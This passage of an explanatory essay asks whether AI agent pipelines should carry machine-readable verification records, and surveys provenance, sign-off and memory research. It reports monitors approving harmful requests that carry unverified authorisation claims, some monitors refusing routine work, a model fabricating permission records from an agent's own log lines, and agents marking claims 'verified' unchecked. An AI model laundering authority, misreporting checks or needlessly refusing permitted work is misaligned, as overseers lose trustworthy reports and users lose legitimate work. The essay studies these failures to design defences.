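When one step's output hash matches the next step's input hash, the steps form a chain even though the item changes each time. SLSA's first build level only requires a project to provide such a record. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third adds protection against tampering during the build, including by the project's own developers. In the housing example, the same method could link the trade page to the research agent's note and the note to the summary. The official could then find the original page, but would still have to read both texts to see whether the summary had changed the meaning.

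In 2024, a trusted maintainer of the compression program XZ Utils put out official releases containing a hidden backdoor. A chain-of-custody record tying the releases to the public source code would have exposed one part of it, a build script that was in the release files but not in the source. The rest was in the public source, disguised as test data, so even an accurate build record would have listed it as legitimate input.

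#### News

News agencies exchange articles and pictures in a format called NewsML-G2. Version 2.36, released by IPTC, adds properties for describing how AI created or enhanced content. A subscribing newspaper can learn from these properties that AI was involved if the agency fills them in and the newspaper's software reads them.

IPTC is also working on smaller pieces of text, which the credentials discussed earlier handle badly. At its autumn 2026 meeting, members considered whether a quotation could be traced to its source with cryptographic proof. On 21 October they voted to set up an Atomic News Working Group, which will design a machine-readable format for news built from the smallest units of journalism instead of whole articles. Its starting points include Sannuta Raghu's News Atom project.

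If the group succeeds, a quotation could keep its history when a reporter or an AI agent copies it from an article. The first link may be the hardest, because the proof has to begin with a recording or transcript that somebody can trust. Even a complete chain would show only that a minister said permits had fallen 12%, not whether the figure was correct.

### Whether a sign-off reflects a real check

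Several of these systems end with a person's signature, which is useful evidence only if that person would have refused to sign faulty work. Studies suggest that doctors often accept faulty work.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, asked six cancer specialists to answer simulated patient messages, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The typical unaided answer had 34 words, the typical AI draft 169, and the typical edited draft 160. The doctors judged 58% of the drafts fit to send without changes, so keeping most of the text was often reasonable. But they judged that 7.1% could have caused severe harm if sent unedited. The small change in length suggests that a signed answer may be closer to what the model wrote than to what the doctor would have written.

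In a later experiment, reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a set of AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged.

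The formula used earlier for AI checkers shows how much such a sign-off is worth. If 80% of drafts are right, and a doctor passes every right draft and two-thirds of the wrong ones, the chance that a signed draft is right is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.67) ≈ 0.86.

The signature raises the chance from 80% to about 86%, but a patient who reads the doctor's name at the bottom probably expects more.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

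None of these studies put real patients at risk, and some doctors may take more care when a mistake could hurt somebody. But doctors in a clinic also have less time and see many good drafts between bad ones, which could make them less watchful. The results are a good reason not to treat a signature as proof of a check until somebody has measured how often that kind of signer catches mistakes. They don't provide an error rate for signed medical notes or police reports.

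### Whether signatures only shift the blame

Critics argue that sign-off rules mainly decide who takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the operator is blamed for failures they had little control over and the system's reputation survives. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. Green warns that the policies can make things worse because faulty systems then appear safe.

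The California police law is open to this criticism. A department can buy software to save officers time and then require each officer to vouch for every fact in the report it produces. If thorough checking would take as long as writing the report, the department saves time only when officers check less than their signatures imply. The earlier case of *Leiske v. Kidd* shows that personal responsibility isn't always enough, since the lawyer who filed the faulty brief knew that AI invents cases.

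The best reply is that blame can lead to more checking if mistakes are likely to come to light. Let e be the chance that a document contains an error that a check would catch, x the chance that somebody later exposes that error, and L the cost to the signer if they do. A signer who cares only about that cost will spend time on a check up to

e × x × L.

Suppose that one report in 20 contains such an error, one error in 50 comes to light, and the officer loses the equivalent of 100 hours of work when an error is exposed. The officer will then spend up to 0.05 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.1 hours, or six minutes, on the check. If one error in five came to light, the limit would rise to an hour. Conscientious officers will spend longer in either case. Still, a signature by itself changes little, because it sets the loss from exposure (L), while the chance of exposure (x) depends on whether anyone keeps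 the draft and the footage and compares them with the report.

SB 524 therefore does more than shift blame, because it requires agencies to keep the evidence that would expose a careless signature. Its effect will depend on how often judges, lawyers and auditors look at that evidence. Agencies can also test officers directly. Axon has offered a setting that inserts obvious mistakes into drafts, and officers have to remove these mistakes before submitting the drafts. Removing an obvious mistake proves only that the officer read the draft. Subtler planted errors would give a better estimate of how many real errors officers miss, as long as the software reliably removed any planted ones left in the draft.

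STOC has gone further by asking authors to show that they understand their papers. Its organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI but must disclose substantive use. Within about two weeks of the paper deadline, they must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the technical difficulties. The *Author Video Instructions* require the author to appear on screen and forbid AI-generated presentations. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor.

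Explaining a proof for 25 minutes is harder to fake than a signature, but it can be faked. AI may help prepare the slides and organise the talk, and viewers can't question the author through a recording. An author can also clearly explain a proof that contains a mistake, so reviewers still have to check the paper.

They don't have to watch the videos either. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more. At 25 minutes each, 1,200 to 1,600 videos would run 500 to 667 hours. If one member of the 99-person programme committee watched each video, that would average five to seven hours per member. A conference could manage that, but a police department or a busy clinic couldn't ask for a 25-minute explanation of every document. It could ask for explanations of a random sample, which would give signers a reason to understand everything they sign.

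## What a machine-readable verification record would hold and how it would combine

Asking a signer to explain a document can work between people, but an agent summarising forty notes needs the status of every claim in a form it can read. A verification record provides this status as structured data attached to the claim. Existing formats hold parts of such a record. For example, FHIR has a status field for diagnoses, and software attestations link files through their hashes. A complete record for a single sentence needs more fields, and rules for what happens when an agent combines several claims into a new one.

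### The fields of a record

The table shows how a record for the building-permit figure might look when the research agent stores it and after the chief economist checks it.

| Field | When the research agent stores the figure | After the chief economist's check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Building permits fell 12% nationwide in 2025" | The same words |
| Hash | A SHA-256 number computed from those words | The same number |
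| Status | Unchecked | Checked |
| Method | None | Compared with the statistics office's annual table |
| Checker | None | The chief economist |
| Scope | None | The percentage, the year and the area, but not how the office counts permits |
| Evidence | Link to the trade association's page, and a hash of a saved copy | The same, plus a link to the table and a hash of a saved copy |
| Date | 2 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
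| Expiry | None | The office's next revision, or 3 March 2027 at the latest |

If the checker is a model, the method field also needs to include the model's measured error rates and the information it was given before its verdict.

The hash lets software detect edits. If an editor cuts the word "nationwide", the sentence no longer matches its hash, and the software can set the status back to "unchecked". It would do the same for a corrected comma, so the checker would sometimes have to review an edit that hadn't changed the meaning.

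The record has an expiry date because statistics offices revise their figures. A check that was correct in March may refer to a number the office has since replaced. When the date passes, the software automatically lowers the status. It also has to look up whether anyone has withdrawn the check in the meantime, as happened with Nikon's revoked camera certificates.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do back to evidence, would add two things to the record, whether a remembered item conflicts with others and what it has influenced since. It argues that holding an agent to account for what it remembers requires knowing both. The second would be especially useful here. If the chief economist finds out that the official table was wrong, a list of every memo and report that relies on the figure would show which ones to correct.

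### How records combine

Three rules govern the status field:

1. A derived claim takes the lowest status among the inputs it depends on.
2. Only an endorsement raises a claim's status.
3. An edit resets the status to "unchecked".

An agent could break the second rule by writing "checked" in the field without doing a check, so the software should accept a higher status only from a listed checker.

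Suppose the consultancy wants to estimate how many homes builders will finish from the 2025 permits. It has three inputs, one of which nobody has checked yet.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The country issued 50,000 permits in 2024 | Checked |
| Permits fell 12% in 2025 | Unchecked |
| 90% of permits lead to a finished home | Checked |
| The 2025 permits will lead to about 39,600 homes | Unchecked, because of the second input |

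The estimate is 50,000 × 0.88 × 0.90 = 39,600. Under the first rule it counts as unchecked, even though two of its three inputs have passed a check. If the economist then endorses the 12% figure, the estimate's status can rise too, because that figure was its only unchecked input.

A rule that looked only at the inputs would have a serious flaw, since people can draw a bad conclusion from good figures. The reasoning has to count as an input too. For a conclusion C that rests on inputs A₁ to Aₙ and a step of reasoning R, the status is

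status(C) = min(status(A₁), …, status(Aₙ), status(R)).

In the example, R is a multiplication, so a program can check it. If the consultancy then recommended that the government subsidise builders, no calculation could check that recommendation, and it would stay unchecked until a person examined the argument for it.

When an input turns out to be false, a conclusion that relied on it should go back to "unchecked", since a conclusion can be true even when one argument for it fails. This needs separate treatment because, if "refuted" were the lowest status, the first rule would mark the estimate as refuted along with the 12% figure.

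Checks also don't always fit on a single scale. One input might have passed a check of its number and another a check of its definition, and neither status is lower than the other. The software can then keep only the checks that every input passed. If the checker confirmed the number and the year for one input but only the number for the other, only the numbers in the conclusion are supported.

### Biba's integrity levels and tainted data

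The lowest-status rule comes from computer security. In 1977 Kenneth Biba published a model for protecting military computers against improper changes to their data. Its purpose was to stop unreliable data from contaminating reliable data, whereas better-known models of the time aimed to keep secrets from leaking. In Biba's model, every program and every file has an integrity level. Under one version, the low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a file drops to the lower of the two levels:

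new level of the program = min(level of the program, level of the file).

The program can then change only files at or below its new level. Biba proved that if information passes from one file to another through any chain of programs, the last file's level cannot be higher than the first's. Applied to claims, this rule means that a claim marked "unchecked" keeps that mark no matter how many agents repeat it.

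Biba also saw that the policy would be awkward to use because a program's level could only fall. A program could lose the right to change files it needed, and the only remedy was to restart it. Similarly, after reading one unchecked note, the summarising agent would have to mark everything it wrote as unchecked, even a sentence copied from a checked note. Designers can avoid this by having the agent list the inputs each sentence depends on. This makes the labels more precise, but an agent that omits an input can give the sentence too high a status.

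Another variant blocks nothing and only records the lowest-level data that could have affected each file. This seems a better model for reports and memos than the strict version. The consultancy may have good reasons to print an unchecked figure, provided readers can see that it is unchecked.

Programmers use a similar method, taint tracking, to protect websites. In a language such as Perl, text that a visitor types into a form starts out as tainted, and any value computed from it is tainted too. The program can't then use a tainted value for anything dangerous, such as a command to the operating system. Perl removes the mark when the program extracts part of the text with a search pattern, on the assumption that only safe text would match. But Perl has no way to check whether the pattern tests anything, and a programmer in a hurry can write one that matches everything. Endorsements have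 the same weakness, because the rule about the lowest input achieves very little if any model's approval can raise a claim's status.

### One unchecked input in a hundred

The lowest-status rule becomes harsher as conclusions rest on more claims. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 inputs and each has a 1% chance of being unchecked, independently of the others. The chance that all of them have passed a check is

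0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If people had checked 99% of the inputs, only 37% of such conclusions would count as checked. For 95% of the conclusions to count as checked, no more than about 1 in 2,000 inputs could be unchecked.

| Inputs behind each conclusion | Conclusions that count as checked if 1% of inputs are unchecked | The same if 5% are unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 40 | 67% | 13% |
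| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

Unchecked claims probably come in batches, for instance when an agent takes a dozen figures from the same web page, so they would affect fewer conclusions than the table suggests. Even so, a label on half of a report's conclusions gives readers little help in choosing what to check, and they may learn to ignore it.

The rule can also be too generous. Suppose all 100 inputs have passed a check, but each still has a 1% chance of being wrong. The rule labels the conclusion "checked", yet the chance that every input is right is again only 37%, if their errors are independent. A few ordered status levels can't show how small risks accumulate. Calculating the combined risk requires the error rate of each check, which is a good reason to keep those rates in the record.

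One way to soften the rule is to weight each input by how much the conclusion would change if the input were wrong. If permits really fell by 2%, builders would finish about 44,100 homes instead of 39,600, so the unchecked figure matters to the estimate. It would hardly matter to the claim that they will finish fewer than 50,000, which holds unless permits rose by more than 11%. Software can work out the weights for a calculation. For an argument in prose, somebody has to judge how much each input matters, and that judgement would also need to be checked.

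A simpler option is a threshold, where the consultancy could treat a conclusion as checked if at least 95 of its 100 inputs are. If each input had a 1% chance of being unchecked, more than 99.9% of conclusions would pass. But the few unchecked inputs might include the one that everything else depends on. A writer could also hide a doubtful figure by surrounding it with trivial facts that are easy to check.

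Splitting a broad conclusion into narrower ones makes the result more useful while keeping the strict rule. If ten separate claims rest on ten inputs each, about nine of the ten will count as checked. The chance that all ten do is still 37%, so splitting doesn't reduce the checking left to do, but readers can see which part of the report has the gap.

The record can also list the unchecked inputs. In the original example, a conclusion that fails the rule has 1.6 unchecked inputs on average, so the list would be short, and a reader with an hour to spare would know what to check. This looks like the best of the four remedies, because it hides nothing and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of weights.

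### How Lean reports a gap

Mathematicians already use software that tracks gaps in proofs from one result to the next. In the programming language Lean, they write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Lean automatically tracks the axioms (statements assumed without proof) that each proof depends on.

In Lean, mathematicians can type "sorry" in place of an unfinished part of a proof and carry on. In an online discussion, rzeta0 asked how Lean ensures that one part of a complicated proof hasn't used an unproven result from another (rzeta0, Miller and Buzzard, 2024). Kyle Miller explained that "sorry" uses a special axiom that can prove anything, and that only convention makes people treat it as an unfinished proof. Lean gives a warning but still accepts the work, and Kevin Buzzard added that it also accepts later proofs that use the unfinished result.

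Lean's safeguard against incomplete proofs is a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those it inherits from other theorems. According to Lean's reference manual, a finished proof should show only three standard axioms. If the axiom "sorryAx" also appears, the theorem or something it relies on is incomplete. A gap in a minor result therefore shows up in the list for every theorem that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

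Lean's list of axioms is more informative than the lowest-status rule, which gives only a level. If a proof uses an axiom that a mathematician added, the list includes its name, so a reader can see that the theorem depends on it. But unfinished proofs all appear under the same name, so the list shows that there is a gap but not where. A verification record could avoid this by giving each unchecked claim its own identifier.

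Proof checking has a parallel to the rule about edits. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for a proof-checking tool, lists the reasons the tool rejects a submission, including the use of "sorry", the use of an unapproved axiom, and a change to the theorem's statement. Without the last check, someone could prove an easier theorem and submit it under the original name.

The method works on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard, who had been leading a multi-year project with the same goal, notes that the proof completes a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise.

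If the final theorem depends on all 29,500 intermediate ones, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a gap, the chance that the whole proof was complete would be about 5%. The strict rule is practical here because Lean checks every step, so no input has to go unchecked.

Few other claims can have such a checker. Even in mathematics, as Anthropic explains, a proof written for Lean has to include every step that a human author would skip, and only a tiny fraction of existing mathematics is in a form Lean can use. The permit figure can't be proved at all. Lean could confirm that a fall from 50,000 to 44,000 is 12%, but somebody still has to find out whether the country issued 44,000 permits. For claims like this, the status field can only hold a report that a person or program checked the claim, and readers have to decide how far to trust it.

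### Ways of carrying the record

A record also has to reach the next agent. Designers can send a claim's status with its text in several ways, and each fails differently.

| Method | What the next agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A word in the text | "Unchecked", beside the claim | Summaries often drop it |
| Fields that the model copies out | The claim and its record, as the last model rewrote them | The model can omit or change a field |
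| A record kept by software | The record, from a store that no model can edit | The software must match each new sentence to the right record |
| Hidden-state signals | Numbers from inside the last model | People can't read them, and both models have to be compatible |
| A link to the original log | A summary, with a way back to the source | The agent may not follow the link |

#### Records that models copy

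Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether models pass on a record when they have to write it out themselves. They used only claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim went through five stages, and at each one a model with 4 to 8 billion parameters wrote a short summary for the next.

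In the text-only version, each model received only the previous summary. In the other version, it received the claim together with its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return all of these in labelled fields. Some chains used the same model five times. The mixed chain used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite models, always in that order.

A separate model then compared each summary with the original claim. The table shows the results after the fifth stage.

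| | One model, text only | One model, with records | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning unchanged | 63% | 97% | 31% | 96% |
| Contradicts the original | 11% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| Average share of the text that is unsupported additions | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |

In the mixed chain without records, most of the loss of meaning happened at the fourth stage, run by the Mistral model, where the share of claims with their meaning unchanged fell from 79% to 42%. Because the models always ran in the same order, the experiment can't show whether the Mistral model caused the drop or received summaries that were already hard to work with.

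The improvement with records is very large, but two features of the experiment make it hard to interpret. The first is that the prompt asked every model for a "concise verified summary", although the models had no new evidence and nobody verified anything. Cao and Dou acknowledge this. A model given this prompt may have tried to correct a claim from memory or add supporting detail, and either would count as damage. The text-only models had no field reading "unsupported" to discourage them from doing so. The prompt is also a small example of the problem under study, because it called unchecked claims "verified".

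The other difficulty is that the models probably just copied the claim from one field to another. With records, every output in the first three stages of the mixed chain kept the original meaning, and the measured distance in meaning from the original was 0.000. Copying does preserve a claim, but a summarising agent that has to fit forty notes into a page can't copy them all. A fairer comparison would have given the text-only models a labelled field for the claim, without the other information. That would show how much of the gain came from the layout and how much from knowing the claim's status. Cao and Dou say that future work should test the parts of their framework individually.

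The records survived less well than the claims. The Mistral model returned a complete record only 64.6% of the time, while each of the other four models in the mixed chain did so at least 99.6% of the time. One wrong source or miscounted step was enough for a record to fail the test, so many of the failed records may still have had the right support status.

Each stage's score compares the record a model returned with the one it received, so the Granite model's 99.9% at the last stage doesn't mean that records damaged earlier had been restored. Cao and Dou don't report how many records stayed complete through all five stages, but their figures put the share between 64.2% and 64.6%. The fourth stage sets the upper limit, and the lower limit applies if no record failed at more than one stage.

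A pipeline that loses part of its record in more than a third of cases isn't dependable. The failures came from copying status fields, which software can do perfectly without a model. If software did the copying and applied the rules, the model would only have to write the new sentence and list the claims it used. Hu recommends a similar design.

#### Signals from inside the model

Shi and colleagues want the next agent to learn what an earlier one was unsure about, which a confidence score can't show. A score of 60% could mean that the question was ambiguous, the search found too little, or two sources disagreed. Each problem calls for a different response, such as asking the user, searching again or comparing the sources.

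One proposal is to pass on part of the model's hidden state, the lists of numbers it computes internally before producing each word. The simplest version converts these numbers into a risk score, which loses much of the detail. A richer version turns them into a few extra inputs for the next model, and the richest passes on part of the hidden state directly.

Their experiment used a small model, Qwen-1.5B, and questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires combining several facts. The model wrote a search query, read the results from the web and answered. It did this 20 times per question, and the researchers grouped answers with the same meaning. They measured the model's uncertainty with the formula

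H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all 20 answers agree, H is zero. If they split evenly between two answers, H is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and it rises further as the answers scatter.

The researchers then tried to predict whether a question had high or low uncertainty from four kinds of handoff: the answer alone, or the answer with a score, a description of the doubt in words, or a signal from the hidden state. The hidden-state signal gave the best predictions. The dataset's easy, medium and hard labels were a poor guide, because the model's uncertainty varied about as much within each level as between levels.

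The result makes it plausible that text leaves out some of the information a model holds about its own uncertainty, but it comes from one small model and one kind of task. The receiver in this test was a program that predicted uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent would act more sensibly with the signal. H measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times has an H of zero.

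Shi and colleagues acknowledge practical limits. The method needs access to a model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet often don't provide, and the sending and receiving models have to be compatible. People can't read the signal, so the researchers advise sending a plain summary with it. The signal carries only the model's confidence, so it could add to a verification record but not replace one.

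#### Memory that keeps its sources

Many claims reach an agent from its own long-term memory, where their verification status is particularly easy to lose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds that the main methods for condensing memories discard the record of where each fact came from. The agent then can't trace a fact to its source when somebody challenges it.

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a system that keeps the original conversation in a log that nothing can alter and links every summary to it. In the paper's example, a summary reduces a user's severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", so an agent can't tell from the summary whether a snack is safe. A small model, the router, decides whether the summaries are enough to answer a question. If they aren't, the agent follows the links to the original pages.

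On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, TierMem answered 85.1% correctly, compared with 87.3% for a version that always read the log and 75.5% for one that used only summaries. Zhu and colleagues report that TierMem read 54.1% less text than the version that always read the log, but this figure excludes the text its router read. Including that text, the reduction is about 46%.

The links accounted for little of the overall gain. Without them, the agent had to search the whole log, and accuracy was only 1.5 points lower, at 83.6%. The difference was larger on questions where the agent consulted the log, with accuracy of 81.7% with links and 77.5% without. The router was the weaker part, sending the agent to the log in only 71.7% of the cases where the summaries had lost the answer. In the rest, the agent answered from an inadequate summary. A link to the evidence in a verification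 record likewise helps only if something prompts the reader to follow it.

After consulting the log, TierMem can write what it found into a new summary, a step Zhu and colleagues call "verified write-back". When they asked the same questions in three rounds, the number the agent answered correctly from summaries alone rose from 819 to 1,083 out of 1,540, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. The test is favourable to write-back because real users seldom repeat identical questions.

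*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that store quotations, inferences and search hints as the same sort of text and can no longer tell them apart. It calls this "provenance-role collapse". *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) distinguishes this from a related fault, in which an agent lets a stored note trigger actions that the note never had permission to trigger.

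The MemIR system stores three types of item separately. Evidence consists of exact passages from the conversation. Cues, such as names and dates, help the agent search. Claims are statements a model has drawn from the evidence, and they are the only items the agent may treat as facts. The software does not store a claim unless it is linked to at least one passage. If a search finds a passage with no claim attached, the system discards the passage. If the remaining claims don't answer the question, the agent is told to reply that the evidence is insufficient.

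MemIR did better than earlier systems on most tests. On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about much longer conversations, it averaged 48.3, and the next best system averaged 40.7. The result most relevant to verification status is on questions that an agent should decline to answer, where MemIR scored 37.5 and the best rival 25. If the questions are spread evenly over the benchmark's ten categories, the gap is only five questions out of 40, and MemIR still failed on most of them. On LoCoMo questions that required combining several facts, MemIR scored 70.2, lower than one older system's 74.8. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning still depends heavily on the model that writes the answer.

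Both designs come close to a verification record, but they use words like "verified" and "supported" more narrowly than such a record would. In TierMem, a finding is verified if the log contains it. In MemIR, a claim is supported if it has a link to a passage, even though a model chose the passage and may have misread it. If the research agent's log held only the trade association's page, both systems could trace the 12% fall to that page and present it as a well-grounded fact, but the status field would still have to read "unchecked".

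## Whether AI agent pipelines should carry verification records

The case for adding verification records to a pipeline rests on four premises:

1. Later decisions depend on whether anyone has checked a claim.
2. A reader can't recover that status from the claim's text alone.
3. Prose doesn't reliably carry the status from one agent to the next.
4. A structured record can carry it at an acceptable cost.

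If all four are true, pipelines should carry such records. The evidence for the first three is much better than for the fourth.

### How well the premises hold

In Hu's main experiment, removing an "unverified" mark changed what many monitors approved, but the effect was smaller on requests that other researchers had written. Hu gave nine local models 754 harmful requests from a benchmark called WildGuard, each with a claim that somebody had authorised it. On average, the models approved 22.5% of the requests when the claim was marked as unverified and 29.8% when it wasn't. On 250 unsafe actions from a second benchmark, ATBench, the rates were 62.9% and 73.5%. Even a claim marked as unverified raised approval above the rates with no claim, which were 15.6% on WildGuard and 53.0% on ATBench.

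Status therefore affects decisions, but preserving it doesn't necessarily improve them. Several of Hu's monitors ignored the mark, and others turned down routine work because of it.

The second premise is true almost by definition. "Permits fell 12%" reads the same before and after the chief economist compares it with the official table. A reader can check the figure again, but that won't reveal whether somebody has already done so. The databases where agents store memories may not help either. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examined how several of them handle withdrawn facts. None of them distinguished a fact assessed as current from one never assessed.

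There is strong evidence that the unverified status of AI output gets lost when small models pass work along in prose. The evidence for the most capable models is more limited and comes mostly from studies of lost instructions and from a few closely examined sessions.

The fourth premise is mostly untested. Cao and Dou tested only records that models copied out themselves, and none of the experiments described so far measured whether a record kept by software improves decisions or how much staff time it takes.

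The argument also assumes that somebody will use the record. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data, gives some reason to doubt this. Since March 2025, developers have been able to label their MCP tools, for example as able to delete data. A year later, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported on its blog that many tools still had no labels, and that no client program (the software that connects an agent to the tools) showed the labels when asking users to approve an action. When somebody proposes a new label, one maintainer asks what a client would do differently because of it. For a verification record, a good answer would be that the consultancy's software won't print an unchecked figure until somebody accepts the risk.

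### Whether the recipient should check anyway

An argument from network engineering suggests that recipients should do their own checking, whatever they have been told. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, argue that some functions work completely only with the knowledge and help of the programs at the two ends of a system. Building them into the middle may improve performance but can't replace the work at the ends.

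Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. A disk, the copying program or the network might damage the file, and a perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these threats. They recommend storing a checksum, a short number that works much like a hash, with the original. The receiving computer reads the copy from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it back to be compared with the original checksum. If the two differ, the program copies the file again.

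A case at MIT shows what can happen without that final step. The network there checked data on every hop between machines called gateways, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. But the checks didn't cover data stored inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

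A pipeline could fail in the same way if the checker read the wrong table and every agent faithfully passed on "checked". The ministry would then rely on the figure just as the programmers relied on the network. On this view, the ministry's official should look up the permit figure in the official table, and the record adds little.

The best reply is that checking facts takes far longer than comparing checksums. If a report contains 40 claims and each takes half an hour to check, the official needs 20 hours. If records show that someone has already compared 30 of the claims with official sources, the official could check the other ten and recheck four of the 30, which would take seven hours. Saltzer and colleagues allow for this kind of help. They point out that if a network loses one message in a hundred, long files will rarely arrive intact on the first try, so some effort to make the network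 more reliable is worthwhile.

The file example also depends on a record, because the final comparison needs the stored checksum. A verification record can work in a similar way if the chief economist creates it, no agent can rewrite it, and the official's software compares the sentence it receives with the stored hash. The end-to-end argument is a good reason not to trust a series of agents to repeat the word "unchecked", but it is a much weaker objection to a record that goes unaltered from the checker to the final reader.

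The official still has to recheck the claims that matter most to the decision, because earlier checkers may not have known which ones would matter.

### False marks and missing marks

An agent can also write "verified" without having checked anything. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model kept a memory of who had permission to do what. Over three rounds, the researchers added the acting agent's own log lines to the history this model read. The model created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 in a control group that received neutral text. In nearly all the failures that came from a log line, the model had misread a refusal, an order or a request to ask somebody senior as permission.

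These false permissions raised the rate of unauthorised actions by less than three percentage points. The effect on legitimate actions was larger, with their rate 14.3 points lower than in the control group by the third round. In the cybersecurity tasks, the memories also retained fewer genuine permissions. A pipeline that lets agents update its records freely may therefore block proper work as well as allow some improper work.

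The experiment also suggests a defence in which software refuses to raise a claim's status when the only evidence is the agent's own words. This would have blocked all 171 of those records. Software can't detect a careless check that cites a real source, but people can look for those by rechecking a random sample of claims. If six of the official's 30 "checked" claims had false records, rechecking four would expose at least one of them 61% of the time, and rechecking eight would do so 87% of the time.

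A log that the agent can't write to would provide better evidence. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, a program that runs in a protected part of a computer's processor. It checks each of an agent's tool calls against a written policy and produces a signed record that outsiders can verify without trusting whoever runs the computer. If the research agent claimed to have queried the statistics office's database, the record would show whether it had made the call.

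The record wouldn't show whether the agent had read the right column, and cMCP doesn't yet cover what happens inside the tool's server. Siddique also cites an attack in which people with physical access to a machine used a device that cost less than $1,000 to extract the keys behind such signatures.

How much protection a record needs depends on its use. MCP's maintainers distinguish between hints, which inform a decision, and contracts, which a system enforces. Records that help an official decide what to check first are hints, and they remain useful even if a few are wrong. If software releases a payment because a record contains the word "checked", one false record can do real damage, so the pipeline needs signatures and a fixed list of accepted checkers.

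Accurate marks can also fail if there are too many of them. If 95 of a report's 100 claims are marked "unchecked", readers will probably stop noticing the word. Marking the five checked claims instead would give the same information with far fewer marks. It would also be safer, because losing a "checked" mark only causes somebody to repeat a check, while losing an "unchecked" mark makes a claim look more reliable than it is.

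This works only if readers treat unmarked claims as unchecked, and both Hu's monitors and the people in the fact-checking experiments tended to treat them as checked. Software can help by showing "no record of a check" beside an important claim that arrives without a verification record. Similarly, MCP's rule for tools is that a client should assume an unlabelled tool can change or destroy data and reach the outside world, though the maintainers say that clients vary in how strictly they apply this.

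### Costs, confidential sources and better models

Software can fill in the hash, the date and the name of the model, and only the check itself takes much time. But busy staff faced with nine fields may fill in the method and scope without much thought, and a careless record is worse than marking the work "unchecked". A consultancy could reasonably require the full form only for figures it intends to publish.

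Records can also reveal things that people have good reason to hide, such as a journalist's source or a company's methods. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a standard for communication between agents from different developers, makes this kind of privacy a principle, so agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. A record can keep a source private by naming the checker and the method but not the source. For example, a newspaper could sign the statement "two editors heard the recording" without publishing the recording. Outside readers would then have to trust the newspaper, because they couldn't repeat the check.

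Better models may weaken the case for records. They make fewer mistakes, so each check prevents less harm. They also make checking faster. If the ministry's own agent can open the official table and confirm the permit figure in seconds, a record of someone else's check saves almost no time. This objection is serious for public facts and is likely to become stronger.

The argument is weaker for facts that leave no public trace. Even a more capable model can't tell from a memo whether the chief economist approved the figure, what an official said by telephone, or whether a laboratory repeated a measurement, unless somebody recorded it. Records would also show when several quick checks all relied on the same table.

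### A default rule for the recipient

The main alternative to carrying records is a rule that recipients treat anything relayed as a report and anything without a record as unverified. If a summary contains "permits fell 12%", the next agent would conclude only that somebody had reported a fall. Developers can adopt this rule without agreeing on a common format, and losing a record is safe because the recipient then treats the work as unverified.

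Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models is close to this rule. The January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions it should normally give weight to, from all other sources. The principals are Anthropic, the operator (usually a business that builds a product on Claude) and the user. When one Claude directs others as subagents, it should treat what they send back as "conversational inputs", the same category as search results. Any instruction in such an input counts as information and not as a command. If a subagent reported that the chief economist had approved the permit figure, the directing Claude would therefore still need to find out whether the economist had approved it.

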